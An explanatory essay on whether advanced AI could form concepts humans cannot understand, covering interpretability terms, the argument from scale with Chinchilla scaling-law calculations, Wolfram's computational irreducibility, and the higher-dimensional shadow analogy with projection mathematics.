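# Can advanced AI find patterns that humans cannot perceive? The argument from scale, the shadow analogy and the reply from interpretability

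## What does it mean to say that AI finds patterns humans cannot perceive?

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, which are programs built around a very large set of adjustable numbers. They learn from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers choose the examples and the training procedure, and the procedure sets the numbers. Trained networks can translate text or read X-rays, but their makers usually cannot explain in detail how they do it. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

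Many people expect more than this ordinary opacity. They argue that a network with enough data and computing power will form internal representations that no person can comprehend, and some compare what we see of such a system to the shadow of a higher-dimensional object. Interpretability researchers disagree about how far this is true. The disagreement is partly about meaning, because "patterns that humans cannot perceive" covers at least five different situations, four of which are familiar from daily life.

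### From an input to a point in space

A neural network works only on numbers, so its input must first be converted into numbers. For a picture, these can be the brightness values of its pixels. A language model, which predicts the next word of a text, looks up each word (strictly, each token, which may be a fragment of a word) in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called an embedding. According to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*, the list has 4,096 entries in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3. In the same article, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick compares embeddings to a game of Twenty Questions, in which "dog" would score high on "furry" and low on "metallic". In a trained network, though, nobody picks the questions, and people cannot interpret many of the entries. Still, words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers,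 so the list for "dog" is closer to the list for "cat" than to the list for "chair".

The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, often "replace anything negative with zero". Suppose the numbers 3 and 1 arrive. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 computes 2×3 − 1×1 and passes on 5. A second neuron, with weights −1 and 1, gets −2 and passes on 0. The layer's activations for this input are (5, 0), which can be plotted as a point on paper. A layer of 4,096 neurons gives a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, one for each entry in the list. The next layer takes these activations as input, and the last layer produces the output, such as a probability for every possible next word. Language models add a step called attention, which mixes in numbers from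 other words of the text. Training compares the output with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

Anyone who has the model's weights can inspect all of this arithmetic. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the interpretability researcher to a physicist who knows every particle perfectly and can move each atom at will. Such a physicist would still lack an account of the weather. People likewise lack a description of a neural network at a useful level, and the dispute is over whether such a description always exists.

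### Representations, features and concepts

A representation is an internal state of a model that tracks some regularity in its inputs and affects what the model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase three tests by Jacqueline Harding for whether a model represents a property, such as "this sentence is in French". First, the activations must carry information about the property, so that a simple classifier trained on them (a probe) can tell French sentences from others. Second, the model must use that information, so its performance on French text should drop if researchers delete it from the activations. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. If researchers copy the relevant part of the activations from a French sentence into the processing of an English one, the model should become more likely to treat the English as French.

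The tests exclude arbitrary groupings that play no part in the model's computation, because the model has not discovered them. Otherwise, "patterns nobody can perceive" would be trivial to find. There are endlessly many ways to group the points of an activation space, nearly all of them arbitrary, and people have names for almost none of the groups.

A feature is a component of a model's activations, often a direction in activation space, that responds to one property of the input. Many single neurons don't fit this definition, though researchers once hoped they would, because they respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Directions often fit better. For example, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a vector near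 the embedding of "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes activations as a sum of features. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and strengths x₁ and x₂, the activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

The word "feature" is less settled than the formula suggests. Researchers apply it to neurons, directions and parts of larger circuits, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) identifies a second confusion, between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The direction inside the model is the vehicle, and "in French" is the content. Researchers can identify a vehicle precisely without knowing its content.

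A definition of "feature" can also settle in advance whether humans can understand what a model finds. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as the presence of a humanly understandable concept in the input, which would have fit all their examples. They held back because if a system like AlphaFold, which works on protein structure, found an important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is less consistent. Its broad use of "feature" covers only representations of human-interpretable concepts, but its definition of a concept is wider.

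That wider definition is more useful here. A concept is a distinction that a person or a model can draw and use again. Barez and colleagues define it as a reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise", and that need not have a natural human description. A human concept is one that people can state or learn, even if they have no word for it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Russian, which requires its speakers to distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*). English does not, but English speakers can learn the difference from a paint chart.

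### Five ways to miss a pattern

The simplest case is a signal that the human senses do not register. A television remote flashes infrared light that nobody can see, though many phone cameras show it. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, which record how an array of gas sensors reacts to a smell over time. A signal can also fall within the range of the senses but be too faint to notice. Bereska and Gavves discuss changes to an image that no viewer can detect but that make a network misclassify it. An instrument can convert infrared light into something visible. The image changes are a harder case, because magnifying them usually reveals only what looks like noise, which doesn't explain why they affect the network.

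Other patterns are in plain view, but people overlook them. The white space between the "E" and the "x" of the FedEx logo forms an arrow, which many people miss for years but see easily once they have noticed it. People can overlook scientific ideas in the same way. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Artiles and others on an "alien space of science", made up of coherent research directions that existing research communities are unlikely to propose. Despite the name, people can understand the ideas in that space, and scientists can test a hypothesis from it like any other once somebody has written it down.

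A third possibility is a pattern with too many weak parts for anyone to hold in mind. A spam filter, for example, adds up small hints from hundreds of words, none of which marks a message as spam on its own.

Weak cues gain strength faster than most people expect when they are combined. Suppose each cue points to the right answer 55% of the time, the cues err independently, and we choose the answer that the majority point to. With 11 cues, the majority is right about 63% of the time. With 101 cues, the average number of correct ones is 55.55, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) is about 5. A majority requires 51, which is roughly one standard deviation below the average, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 cues, the average is about 551 and the standard deviation about 16. A majority requires 501, which is more than three standard deviations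 below the average, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

A typical message with 101 cues has 55 or 56 pointing one way and 45 or 46 the other, which looks like no pattern at all to someone inspecting that message alone. Experience with a single cue would not help much either. To tell a 55% cue from a coin toss with fair confidence, a person would have to track it over about 400 messages, and then do the same for every other cue. Although nobody could see the pattern in a single message, the rule is simply to count the cues and follow the majority.

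The example overstates the gain from combining cues and may understate how hard the resulting rule is to describe. Real cues overlap, which reduces the gain; if all 101 were copies of one another, the majority would be right only 55% of the time. A real network also gives its cues unequal weights and lets them interact, so a word may count towards spam in one message and against it in another, and the rule may no longer fit in a sentence. The length of the shortest good description depends on the particular network and can't be inferred from a person's inability to see the answer at a glance.

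Fourth, people may be able to verify a result without understanding it. A person can check every row, column and box of a finished sudoku without being able to say why a certain cell had to hold a 7. Understanding a result means being able to say why it is correct and to use the idea elsewhere. Pierucci and colleagues raise the possibility that machines will produce proofs and technologies that people can test or use without understanding why they work, but leave open whether this will become more common. The lack of understanding may be temporary, since somebody may work out the reason later.

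In the medical results that people cite most often, a network detects something in a scan that doctors had not seen there. These results could fall under any of the four headings, and finding out which takes separate work.

The fifth claim, the disputed one, is that some patterns cannot be translated into human concepts at all. If so, no better sensor, longer search, bigger notebook or patient teacher would help.

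### Alien concepts

The claim is usually stated in terms of two overlapping sets, the concepts machines have (M) and the concepts humans have (H). M − H contains the concepts that machines have and people do not. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) take this framing from earlier work by Kim and illustrate it with move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The move surprised top players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that behind it lay some general pattern on the board that people have yet to understand. They add that the overlap between M and H is inexact, because a network's concept of positive sentiment, for example, will probably differ from ours on close inspection.

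Ayonrinde and Jaburi write C_M for the concepts a machine can understand and C_H for those the human interpreter can understand. Some concepts now in C_M but outside C_H can become understandable to people with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. The rest are alien concepts, which matter to the model's computation but which nobody can effectively translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that few or none of these are vital to how models behave. They call this conjecture the principle of explanatory optimism and offer no argument for it.

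Pierucci and colleagues define nearly the same thing under the name "xeno-representations". For them, M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them, and xeno-representations are the rest, X = M \ H. The word "available" makes this definition a little looser. On a literal reading, a distinction that nobody can state now but that a good teacher could explain next year is a xeno-representation until it is explained, whereas on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition it was never alien. Pierucci and colleagues do write of eventually translating some of these structures. Anyone who reports finding a xeno-representation would therefore still have to show that it is untranslatable, which is the more interesting claim.

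So far there is no agreed example of either. The xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues describe are hypothetical. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), an analysis of features extracted from a language model, reports that many of them are not straightforward to interpret and leaves open whether people could in principle understand the concepts involved. Barez and colleagues note that research has concentrated on concepts people readily understand and has barely explored the others. A feature without a good label might be alien, but it might equally be a sum of weak cues, an idea nobody has thought of yet, or a by-product of the extraction method. A failed attempt at labelling looks much the same in all of these cases.

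## Why would more data and computing power put AI beyond human comprehension?

The lack of an agreed example has not settled the matter, because many people expect alien concepts to arrive with larger models. Their reasoning, the argument from scale, runs as follows:

1. Training strengthens whatever in a network improves its predictions, whether or not a person could notice the regularity involved.
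2. Larger networks trained on more data capture more regularities.
3. Human memory, senses and lifetimes are limited, and they do not grow along with the machines.
4. So at some point networks will capture regularities that people cannot comprehend.

The first three lines are mostly right, but the fourth follows from them only with a further assumption about what kind of regularities remain after people and smaller models have found the easy ones.

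### Sutton, Schwartz and Smith

Much of the basis for the argument from scale comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped for a while, but general methods that used far more computation eventually worked better. He names two methods that seem to improve indefinitely as computation increases, search and learning. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises developers to build in only the methods for capturing that complexity, but he does not claim that people could never understand what those methods find.

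In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the Harvard physicist Schwartz (2022) discusses how to recognise top quarks, which are unstable particles, from the debris of their decay. Physicists traditionally look for signs they already know, such as evidence of a W boson. A network trained on simulated decays, with no physics built in, does significantly better. Researchers can extract a few interpretable quantities from the network, but it always outperforms those quantities alone. Schwartz attributes the network's power to the part that these quantities don't capture, and he expects that part to grow. He adds that machines may come to use concepts more powerful than symmetry that humans may never understand, and he looks forward to research that advances "beyond my cognitive horizon".

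The remainder is a real gap in accuracy, but a sum of weak cues, like the spam filter's, could produce it even if a physicist could learn each cue separately. Schwartz's forecast of growth is weaker still. He compared the 540 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, with roughly 10 trillion synapses in a cat's brain and 100 trillion in a human's, and estimated that such models were growing tenfold a year. At that rate, the largest models of 2026 would have about 5 quadrillion parameters. In 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* still referred to hundreds of billions. Schwartz himself calls the estimate crude, and nobody has shown that a parameter is equivalent to a synapse.

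The economics writer Noah Smith makes a related argument that starts from nature instead of brains. His 2023 Noahpinion essay, *The Third Magic*, describes science as a way of reducing experience to simple laws that apply elsewhere. Scientists have found such laws in physics and genetics, but mostly not in language or the economy. Smith quotes three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, who observed in 2009 that an incomplete list of the rules of English grammar runs to over 1,700 pages. They proposed relying on large amounts of data instead of looking for elegant theories of language. Smith sees AI as a tool for using such regularities without first turning them into laws.

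In 2026, Smith gave the name "Cloud Laws" to patterns in nature that people could exploit but that are too complex for anyone to hold in mind, or perhaps even to notice. He used the term in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, a published chat with Anthropic's model. His best example is the language model itself, which applies rules of language that no linguist could write down or teach in a class. Smith thinks people will probably never understand some Cloud Laws, just as a dog will never understand quantum mechanics.

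Schwartz makes a similar comparison with teaching calculus to a cat, but these comparisons are poor evidence. A dog cannot learn any physics, and it has no language to learn it in. People have language, writing and mathematics, and students regularly master ideas that no one had a few centuries ago. Some minds may be as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a dog's, but the comparisons are no evidence for this because it is one of their premises.

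### What training rewards

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the first premise with the astronomer Tycho Brahe. In the late 1500s Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night, but he never found the law behind its motion. A model trained only on texts written up to 1601 would have to predict each new entry in Brahe's journal. Its predictions would improve as it tracked Mars more accurately, including the periods when Mars appears to move backwards across the sky. Training would therefore strengthen any part of the network that modelled how planets move, although nobody alive at the time knew how they did.

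That is correct but incomplete. Training rewards accurate predictions however the network arrives at them, so good predictions on familiar data do not prove that a network has learned the regularity that produced the data. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets fairly well with combinations of circles, and a network could do something similar without learning the law of gravity. A note on the same web page mentions studies in which language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. Transformer describes models that learned to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York almost without error, although their internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes.

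Johannes Kepler later found the elliptical orbits of the planets in Brahe's records, and schoolchildren now learn about them. Brahe had missed a pattern that he could easily have understood, so the story supports the first premise but not the fourth line.

### How much does prediction improve with scale?

For the second premise there is a well-known formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. Perfect certainty about every correct token would give a loss of 0, and a fair coin toss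 between two tokens gives 0.69. Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every continuation. It is above zero because the words so far do not fully determine the next one. The second term is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on limited data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

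In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger network and more data. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation.

For Chinchilla, the size term is 406.4/(7×10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.0835, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4×10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.1632. Together they put the model 0.247 above the floor, for a total loss of 1.937. If both the network and the data were ten times larger, the size term would shrink by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.19, to 0.038, and the data term by a factor of 10^0.28, or 1.91, to 0.086. The loss above the floor would fall to 0.124, about half of what it was. Training computation is roughly proportional to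 N times D, so this halving would take a hundred times as much computation, and the next would take a hundred times as much again.

The change looks smaller when expressed as a probability. The model's geometric mean probability for the correct token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. With these constants, even the ideal predictor would reach only 18.5%.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants by refitting the formula to 240 data points read off a chart in the original paper. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors instead of summing them, and that rounding the exponents had added to the error. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these, the same tenfold step reduces the loss above the floor from 0.157 to 0.069, a fall of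 about 56%.

The corrected constants still predict an improvement, but they also give a higher floor, the loss that no model of any size can get below. With the original constants, the predicted loss for the enlarged model is 1.814, slightly lower than the corrected floor of 1.817. That difference is well within the standard error of 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues report for the floor, E. Even so, a forecast of how much remains to be learned depends heavily on where the floor is, and the two fits give different values for it.

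Research from 2026 makes such forecasts look even less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four collections of training results from the literature and looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. The computation needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. The floor, E, also depends on the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fitted values from 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written text, to 2.40 for RedPajama, which is largely web pages. The revised formula in *Skaling* (2026) mostly extrapolates better than the 2022 one. In one comparison it cut the error for larger networks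 to about a third, though it brought almost no gain at the farthest extrapolation.

None of this suggests that scaling has stopped working. Transformer reports little hard evidence that it will stop soon, and most leading researchers expect more data and computation to keep improving the best models in the near term. The doubts are about how far it can go. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that scaling language models alone will not produce human-level AI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Much recent progress has also come from a kind of training that the formula doesn't cover. Models attempt coding or mathematics problems, and a program checks their answers. Models trained this way can find methods that are absent from their training text. The second premise therefore holds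 as a claim that more data and computation let models find more regularities, though nobody can say with much confidence how many more they will find with a given increase.

### More patterns, or harder ones?

The third premise needs little defense. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take about 24,000 years to finish Chinchilla's training data. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists other human limits, including a very small working memory, slow and effortful arithmetic, and how quickly people forget facts and lose skills.

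However, these are mostly limits on how much one person can take in. A large library also holds more than anyone could read in a lifetime, although people wrote every book in it. People cope with libraries by dividing the work, writing things down and inventing better notation. Schwartz himself says that good notation is of incalculable value in physics. If a network has captured a billion regularities and each one is easy to explain, people can understand any of them, even though nobody will ever know them all.

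The scaling formula does not show which kind of regularity a larger network adds, because it measures prediction and has no term for how hard the captured regularities are to understand. In a toy model, language contains a very long list of equally simple facts, such as how to spell the name of one town. The fact in position k comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.34, and a network with N parameters learns the N most common facts. Its remaining errors come from all the facts further down the list, whose total frequency is very nearly proportional to 1/N^0.34. This has the same form as the size term in the formula, with the published exponent. The loss in the toy model therefore falls along the same curve as in the real measurements, although the last fact learned is just as easy to understand as the first and differs only in being rarer.

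The toy model shows that a network's loss can fall even if every pattern it learns is simple. It does not show that real networks learn only simple patterns, and they certainly learn more than spellings. Getting from the first three premises to the fourth line therefore requires another premise. The natural candidate is that simple patterns eventually run out, after which a network can improve only by capturing regularities that are individually too complex for people to understand.

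Smith's account of science includes something like this premise, since he thinks people have been very good at finding whatever can be reduced to a formula. The premise is plausible for some mature subjects but doubtful for much of science, because people keep overlooking ideas that turn out to be easy to state. If a network found such ideas first, people could follow the improvements it made. The premise also supports less than it seems to, because a pattern too big to hold in mind may still have a short description, as the majority rule for spam cues does, or divide into parts that people can study one at a time. Even without a short description, people might be able to follow a pattern slowly with the help of computers. The strong claim requires untranslatable concepts that people could not understand in any of these ways, and growth in the number or size of patterns does not show that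 any exist. Training on human writing may even make a model's concepts more like human ones. People who think that some concepts are beyond human understanding in principle need a different argument, such as one that compares the number of possible concepts with the number of possible descriptions.

### Where there may be no further pattern to find

The argument from scale also depends on there always being more patterns to find. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram doubts this in *Can AI Solve Science?* because some systems are computationally irreducible. Their rules may be simple and known, but the only way to find out what they will do is to carry out every step. His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell changes colour according to a fixed rule about itself and its neighbours. A child can learn the rule, but if the automaton is irreducible,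 finding its state after a million steps takes about a million steps of work, and no amount of intelligence provides a shortcut.

Wolfram tried this on a neural network of 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters. He trained it on 32 million examples of an automaton's history to predict the second half of each from the first. The network got the simple stretches basically right. On the complicated ones it was often vaguely right but wrong in the details, and small errors grew from step to step. The network was tiny by current standards, and Wolfram noticed sudden improvements during training that might have continued, so the experiment alone doesn't rule out that a larger network would do better. His general case rests on the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that the computations in a complicated system and those that people or AIs can carry out are equally sophisticated.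 The principle is his own conjecture, and other scientists have not generally accepted it.

If he is right, irreducible systems do not widen the gap between machines and people. A fast machine can run the steps and report the result, but it has found no pattern, and a person with a computer can do the same. Similarly, computers have used exhaustive search to work out perfect play for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the forced wins run to hundreds of moves that strong players cannot explain. There may be no explanation shorter than the search itself, in which case the computer is not using a hidden concept that grandmasters lack.

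Wolfram thinks AI could still make discoveries in irreducible systems. He holds that every such system contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, aspects that someone can predict with limited effort, and that AI could help to find them. He gives the example of a cloud of points that looks random until someone turns it to the right angle and an obvious regularity appears. In that example the machine finds the angle, after which anybody can see the pattern.

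Societies and economies are harder to judge. They might contain regularities that a sufficiently capable system could use to steer people in ways nobody could understand. But they might depend so much on chance, and on people's reactions to one another's predictions, that no system could forecast them well. Smith leans towards the first possibility and suggests that language models might in a general sense "solve" social science. His best numerical evidence, in *The Third Magic*, is a study by Khachiyan and colleagues, who trained networks on daytime satellite images to predict the economies of areas a kilometre or two across. The predictions accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in economic levels, but only 32% to 46% in changes over a decade.

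More than half of the variation in growth therefore remained unexplained. Part of it may reflect regularities that a bigger network trained on more images would catch, and part is presumably luck, such as where a firm happened to open a factory. Scale can help only with the regularities, and the figures don't show how large that part is. In his conversation with Claude, Smith wonders whether many Cloud Laws are so fragile that they add little to what simple laws provide, and he guesses that AI might only double the power of natural science. He also expects AI to struggle, as people do, where data are sparse, and to make little progress where people have already found most of what there is to know.

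### Ability does not rise along a single line

The words "at some point" in the fourth line suggest a single scale on which machines will eventually pass the human level. Schwartz's article includes a chart with such a scale, which plots mice, cats, chimpanzees, people and language models by their number of synapses or parameters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no such scale exists. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, so any single score depends on how much weight each kind is given. One reasonable set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, and another equally reasonable set might give it a very different score. People's abilities are uneven too, since they pick up language easily and find abstract logic hard.

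Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks, worse than people at others, and prone to surprising errors even in subjects where it excels. Self-driving cars are an example. According to Transformer, Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, equivalent to hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, yet its cars may still drive in circles for no apparent reason. By comparison, a learner in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence.

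Their objection rules out a single moment when AI as a whole passes beyond human comprehension, but it is less reassuring about particular subjects. People understand one another partly because they share the same strengths and weaknesses, so a system with an unfamiliar mix of them could be harder to understand than one that was better at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against reading too much into silly mistakes. A model that fails a task any child could do might still have learned something about proteins or particle decays that no scientist has understood, and the only way to find out is to examine what it has learned about them.

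## What does the shadow analogy claim, and where does it break down?

Some people accept that intelligence has no single scale but still expect machines to have concepts that humans can't understand. They often explain why with an analogy from geometry. Nobody can see a four-dimensional object, but people can draw and study the three-dimensional shadow it would cast. Likewise, they say, we would know a superior intelligence only by the part of its thinking that can be expressed in our terms.

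The analogy seems to have no canonical source and appears mostly in blog posts. One example is an essay by Phil Van Treuren, written when GPT-4 was the most advanced language model open to the public. He suggests that there may be "4D philosophies" that people cannot comprehend, and that these might have "3D conceptual shadows", simplified descriptions that give us a glimpse of them. He asked GPT-4 for examples, and the five it gave included the "Recursive Purpose Matrix", in which life has a web of interconnected purposes instead of a single one, and "Fractal Self-Existence", in which each self contains endless nested identities.

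Anyone can follow these descriptions, and nothing in them points to a deeper idea that GPT-4 had to leave out. A shadow on a wall is evidence of an object because something must be blocking the light. A paragraph about nested identities is much weaker evidence of a deeper idea, since a model trained on centuries of human philosophy and mysticism could write it without one.

Two other blog posts make stronger claims. *Dimensions of Spatial Perception* (2025), an engineer's post translated from Japanese, says that people take in only a flat image at a glance, so even a three-dimensional graph hides some of its data. It argues that an AI trained to "see" in five, ten or twenty dimensions would not have this problem, and might notice laws of nature that people would find late or never. The AI would then explain these laws to us by mapping them to fewer dimensions, though some might still have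 too many for us to understand. Wheatley (2024), in *Unthinkable thoughts*, applies the idea to minds. If human thought has fewer dimensions than an AI's, two concepts that the AI keeps apart could look identical to us, just as a dog, with two kinds of colour sensor to our three, cannot pick out a red ball on green grass. Wheatley admits that he has no idea what the human limit is, and says it may be so high that nobody lives long enough to reach it, or so low that we reach it constantly without noticing.

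### From Plato's cave to Flatland

The shadow image is much older than AI. In Plato's *Republic*, prisoners chained in a cave see only shadows on a wall and take them for reality. *From Flatland to Hypergraphics* (Banchoff, 1990) traces how 19th-century writers turned this into a story about dimensions. In 1846 the psychologist Gustav Fechner imagined a shadow man who lives on a screen and cannot conceive of a direction perpendicular to it. Plato's prisoners are three-dimensional people who could understand the objects if someone took off their chains, whereas the shadow man's limit is part of his nature. The AI analogy needs Fechner's version because it treats human limits as permanent.

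The best-known descendant is Edwin Abbott Abbott's *Flatland* (1884). Its narrator, A Square, lives in a plane, and a sphere visits him. Science News' *A Stranger from Spaceland* recounts how the sphere describes himself as a stack of circles. The Square sees one circle at a time, edge on, as a line that shrinks to a point and disappears as the sphere leaves the plane.

The Square sees a series of slices rather than shadows. A shadow merges everything along the path of the light, while a slice shows only one level, but shows it exactly. If the Square measured the line as the sphere moved, he could work out the sphere's shape and predict every later measurement, though he would never see a sphere. When the sphere's centre is h inches from his plane, the line is 2√(6.5² − h²) inches long, which gives 13 inches at h = 0, about 8.3 at h = 5 and zero at h = 6.5.

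In *Flatland*, Abbott's Square does something similar by reasoning. Once he has learned about the third dimension, he asks his teacher, the Sphere, to show him the fourth. The Sphere calls the idea "utterly inconceivable", but the Square argues that it must follow from what he has already learned. Abbott thought that people could not conceive of four-dimensional space but could perhaps describe some of what would happen there. Banchoff quotes a later book in which Abbott warns against worshipping a visitor from a higher dimension, because physical or intellectual power is no sign of moral worth.

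The Leipzig astronomer J. P. F. Zöllner was less careful. He reasoned, correctly, that a being with access to a fourth dimension could link two solid rings without cutting either, and he proposed this as a test for the medium Henry Slade. Slade never linked the rings, but he always did something close enough to convince Zöllner. The episode is a reason to insist on definite tests when somebody claims that a mind has access to more than ours does.

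Carl Sagan explained the idea on television in the tenth episode of *Cosmos*, which Upworthy dates to 1980. He used a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. According to Universe Magazine's *How to see the fourth dimension*, he showed viewers its three-dimensional projection, which looks like one cube nested inside another.

### What a single shadow loses

A projection maps a space of many dimensions to one of fewer, and a shadow is an example. With the sun directly overhead, the point (x, y, z) casts its shadow at (x, y). The points (2, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 7) therefore have the same shadow, so the shadow alone doesn't show which point cast it. Many different objects can also cast the same shadow. Gyges, in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, gives the example of a disk and a sphere, which can both cast the same round shadow. In the Platonic Representation Hypothesis,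 the data are the shadows, and neural networks learn from them.

The same thing happens one dimension up. The web article *Tesseract* draws four-dimensional space as a three-dimensional model in which the points (0, 0, 0, −1), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 1) all appear in the same place. Successive points differ by (1, 1, 1, 1), so all three lie along one line of sight.

Projections also distort what they keep. One common way of drawing three perpendicular axes on paper turns the right angles between them into 120° angles. A tesseract has eight identical cubes as its sides, but in its shadow one cube seems to contain all the others, and walls that never meet in the tesseract seem to cut through each other. Viewers can allow for these distortions only if they know how a tesseract is built.

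### How much several shadows recover

Seeing shadows from different angles helps a great deal. A cylinder lit from above casts a circle, as a sphere does, but lit from the side it casts a rectangle, which rules out the sphere. Some wedges also cast both of these shadows. Two slanting cuts through a cylinder, from a line across the middle of its top down to opposite points on the base, leave a wedge that casts a circle from above, a rectangle from the front and a triangle from the side. The third shadow is needed to tell the wedge from the cylinder.

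Outlines alone can't reveal everything about an object, since a hollow ball and a solid one have the same outline from every angle. An X-ray reveals more because it records how much material lies along each line through the object. CT scanners combine many X-rays from different angles to reconstruct the inside of a body.

The Cramér–Wold theorem gives the corresponding result for probability distributions. For a random point X in n dimensions and a direction u, the number u·X is how far the point lies along u. The theorem states that the distributions of u·X for all directions u together determine the distribution of X. This is because a distribution is determined by the averages of the waves exp(i s u·X) for every frequency s and direction u. Each wave varies only along u, so its average can be calculated from the distribution of u·X alone.

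An example with two coins shows why the directions matter. Suppose two fair coins are either tossed separately or always land the same way. Each coin shows heads half the time in both cases, so looking at one coin at a time can't distinguish them. Adding the two results, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, is a projection onto a diagonal, and it does distinguish them. Independent coins sum to 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, while matching coins sum only to 0 or 2. Similarly, someone who studied a network's neurons only one at a time could miss a link between them.

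The theorem requires perfect knowledge of the projection in every direction, so researchers cannot use it to work out how many projections they need in practice. It does rule out one reading of the analogy, in which part of the object stays hidden no matter how many projections people examine. Pierucci and colleagues imagine "xenofolds", structures that no single projection shows whole. If xenofolds lay in the distribution of a model's activations, the full set of projections would still capture them.

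A single projection can also preserve a lot if it keeps enough dimensions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma concerns the distances between n points. In a standard version, k dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance within a fraction ε of its true value if

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

Suppose there are 10,000 points and the squared distances between them may change by up to 50%, so ε is 0.5. The top of the fraction is 36.84 and the bottom is 0.0833, so 443 dimensions are enough. The distances themselves stay between about 71% and 122% of their true values. The original number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, so 443 is enough whether the points started in 4,096 dimensions or a million. Researchers can find a suitable projection by trying random ones and checking the distances.

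The lemma gives no such guarantee for a plot in two or three dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a flat page at most three can, because there is too little room around each point. Any arrangement of the 4,097 points on the page will leave some pair at least 63 times as far apart as another. A reader may therefore see groups and outliers that are not in the data.

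### What counts as a dimension

The shadow analogy assumes that machine concepts have many dimensions in the way that a tesseract has four. This assumption is usually based on the number of activations in a layer, which does not measure how complicated a concept is. Suppose 4,096 thermometers hang in a room that warms evenly. Their readings form a point in 4,096 dimensions, but one number, the temperature, describes them all. Similarly, a model may represent the concept "in French" as one direction in its activation space, and how far the activations extend in that direction is a single number.

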